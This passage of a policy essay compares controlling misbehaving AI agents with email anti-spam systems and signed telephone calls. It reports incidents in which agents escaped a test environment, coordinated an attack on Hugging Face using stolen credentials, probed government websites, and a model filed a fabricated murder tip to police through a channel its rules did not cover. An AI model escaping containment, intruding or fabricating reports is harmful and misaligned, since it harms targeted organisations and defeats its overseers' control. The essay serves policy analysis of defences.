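Each time an agent adapts and tries again, the receiver gets another chance to notice it. Some services also have few substitutes. An agent that needs to receive money would probably find banks as hard to replace as the sellers behind spam did, even if it was inventive about getting past a website's checks.

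### When everyone knows whose agents they were

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board. According to Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026), some of the websites in Anthropic's October disclosure belonged to governments.

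The agents in these cases belonged to large, well-known companies, so there was somebody to hold responsible. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices finding out what the agents had done. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

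None of this prevented the attack. Boone also reports that the agents used stolen credentials, which defeat an identity check the way a hijacked email account defeats DMARC. Hugging Face would have learned sooner whose agents they were if every request had carried a signature, but that would have required the agents to sign while attacking.

Knowing who runs an agent can still help indirectly, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to contain its agents better. After its own incidents, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Someone running a downloaded model under a false name has much less to fear, because investigators would first have to find that person and couldn't ask the model's developer for logs.

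The incidents give mixed evidence on how well receivers can protect themselves. In one, the receiver's ordinary filtering worked better than the operator's instructions and monitoring. During a test by Anthropic, a Claude model sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through the Philadelphia police's online form. The model's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but didn't mention submitting forms. Bot Mutiny reports that the police flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation, while Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

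By contrast, in a set of intrusions that Anthropic had disclosed by the end of July, the company said that none of the affected organisations had noticed anything until it told them (Fortune, 2026). People who receive tips are already looking for nonsense, whereas a successful intruder avoids places where anyone is looking, so the service doesn't notice the intruder and can't refuse it.

### Who pays when a check fails

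Mailbox providers have a direct reason to fight spam, since it annoys their users and fills their servers. The service best placed to stop an agent may have no such reason. Suppose an agent posts a hundred false reviews of a hotel. The hotel loses bookings, but the review site gets more content and may lose nothing until its readers stop trusting it. The company that rents out the agent's server gets paid whatever the agent does, just as access providers got paid while their customers' infected computers sent spam to everyone else.

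Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, but say the law offers no way to enforce this. They suggest first requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This rule could also reach some downloaded models, since Rescorla notes that the most capable ones still need specialised hardware, which many operators would have to rent. The cheapest models, however, run on an ordinary laptop, with no host to apply the rule.

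### Signed telephone calls

The telephone network is a second test of whether signatures can control automated abuse. American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to show whether a caller has the right to use the number on the recipient's screen. Its main target is the illegal robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the federal telecommunications regulator, explains how it works:

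1. The caller's phone company creates a small record of the call, which includes the calling number and a grade of A, B or C.
2. It signs the record, adds the location of the public key, and sends both along with the call.
3. The recipient's phone company fetches the key and checks the signature.
4. It can use the result and the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

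| Grade | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A | it put the call on the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | it put the call on the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number |
| C | it can't vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad |

On paper, this system is stronger than DKIM. Anyone can create a DKIM key, but a phone company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities, and a governing body can take away its right to sign. By signing, the phone company also makes a claim about the customer, while a DKIM signature only identifies a domain. The system has also had time to develop. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026) says companies have been introducing caller authentication for roughly five years, under a law Congress passed in 2019.

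The results are disappointing. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which covers calls received by hundreds of phone companies, found that 54.8 per cent arrived with a signature, the highest share so far. One reason many calls still lack one is that the system works only on networks that use internet technology. Robocalls made up 1.6 per cent of calls with an A, 3.8 per cent of those with a B and 7.8 per cent of those with a C, so the grade is somewhat informative. But more than four times as many calls had an A as had a C, and the two groups therefore contained nearly the same number of robocalls.

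The problem is worse for illegal calls. The FCC cites a finding that 48 per cent of them carry an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of 47 large banks, shops and healthcare companies, and more than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls with a faked recording of President Joe Biden's voice. It had taken its customer's word that the customer could use the number.

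The companies that sign the calls also profit from carrying them, and one firm told the FCC that they earn money from the volume of traffic, "not traffic integrity". Some of the dishonest ones shouldn't be hard to find. The company ZipDX found that 25 carriers, out of nearly 11,000 providers registered with the FCC, accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it analysed. TransNexus found that the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71 per cent of the calls they signed. Honest companies also give wrong grades by mistake, and the FCC isn't sure which problem is larger. It calls unclear rules the "primary cause" of wrong grades, then names dishonest providers as the "main driver".

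Robocallers have adapted too. According to the FCC (2025), they got around the protections by using internet calling companies that have access to phone numbers. A caller with a genuine number doesn't need to fake one, just as a fraudster with a look-alike domain doesn't need to forge a bank's address. TNS, which sells call-screening services, reports that weak signing by smaller carriers has made an A a less reliable sign that a call is legitimate.

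The FCC now proposes that phone companies investigate the companies they accept calls from and cut off any that send illegal calls. This resembles the pressure that blocklists put on internet providers. A company that loses its right to sign calls can appeal to the FCC, a safeguard that email lacks, although no company had appealed by May 2026.

A spam filter can read an email before delivering it, but a phone call has almost no content until somebody answers. The receiving phone company therefore has to rely more on the signature and the caller's record, so false grades do more damage. An agent's visit to a website falls between the two, because the site can read each request but may not be able to tell what the agent is trying to do until several requests later.

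The grades are also a warning for people who want signatures on agents' requests to include more information. A Web Bot Auth signature includes no assurance about the user. If agent services start vouching that they have checked their customers, they will face the same temptation as the phone companies, because they lose income from every customer they turn away. Receivers would need to record how often each service's assurances turned out to be false, and stop trusting the services that were often wrong.

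### Which misconduct the email approach fits

Agents can misbehave in very different ways, and the methods that reduced spam suit some of them much better than others:

| Misconduct | Damage from one failure | What receivers can learn from repetition | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-volume nuisance, such as unwanted messages, heavy scraping and fake accounts | small | a great deal | good |
| Fraud, such as false invoices and stolen cards | large for the victim, sometimes reversible | something, if victims report it | partial |
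| Intrusion into computer systems | large and hard to undo | little, unless targets share what they see | weak |
| Rare catastrophic acts | possibly beyond repair | almost nothing | poor |

High-volume nuisance is the agent problem closest to spam. It has to be large to be worth doing, which gives receivers plenty of evidence, and a service that lets a little through suffers little harm. Open-weight models make almost no difference to defences against it, since a rate limit works the same way against any model. Those defences are unsuitable when the flood consists of requests that people are entitled to make. Loosemore mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400 per cent after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Those objections came from residents using a tool, not from agents acting alone. An office that blocked them as spam would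 deny people a legal right, so it needs faster ways to deal with objections.

The spam model fits fraud less well because a handful of successes can pay for thousands of failures, and AI has made each attempt cheaper. Sender checks also do little against hijacked accounts or an agent in the victim's own browser. Checks on payments are more promising. A bank can delay the first large transfer to a new recipient or ask the customer to confirm it by another route, without needing to know whether a person, a closed model or a downloaded model wrote the invoice. Banks have some reason to act when they must refund the victim, but less when the customer bears the loss.

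The comparison with spam becomes weaker for intrusion. A spammer needs the mail server to accept a message, while an intruder looks for a flaw that allows entry without the server's permission. Reputation systems can block machines that probe many targets, and hosts can disconnect them, but an intruder may need to succeed only once. The main defence is to find and repair the flaws first. Rescorla sees some progress in using AI for this but expects attackers to keep the advantage for some time. Model-level control is therefore more useful against intrusion than against nuisance, even if it only delays the spread of the most capable systems while defenders make repairs.

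The spam model fits rare catastrophic acts worst. On the fear that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the relevant information is already online, and that the hard parts are getting materials, working with them safely and spreading the result. If so, suppliers of laboratory materials and equipment could refuse dangerous customers. But no service checks the questions someone asks a downloaded model at home, and suppliers can't improve their checks as mail operators did, by learning from millions of small mistakes a day.

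For harm of this kind, the pre-release checks that Transformer proposes have the strongest case, because a terrorist can't get a copy of an unreleased model unless someone steals it. The checks would have to apply to every developer with a comparably capable model, since a single release would make the ability available to everyone.
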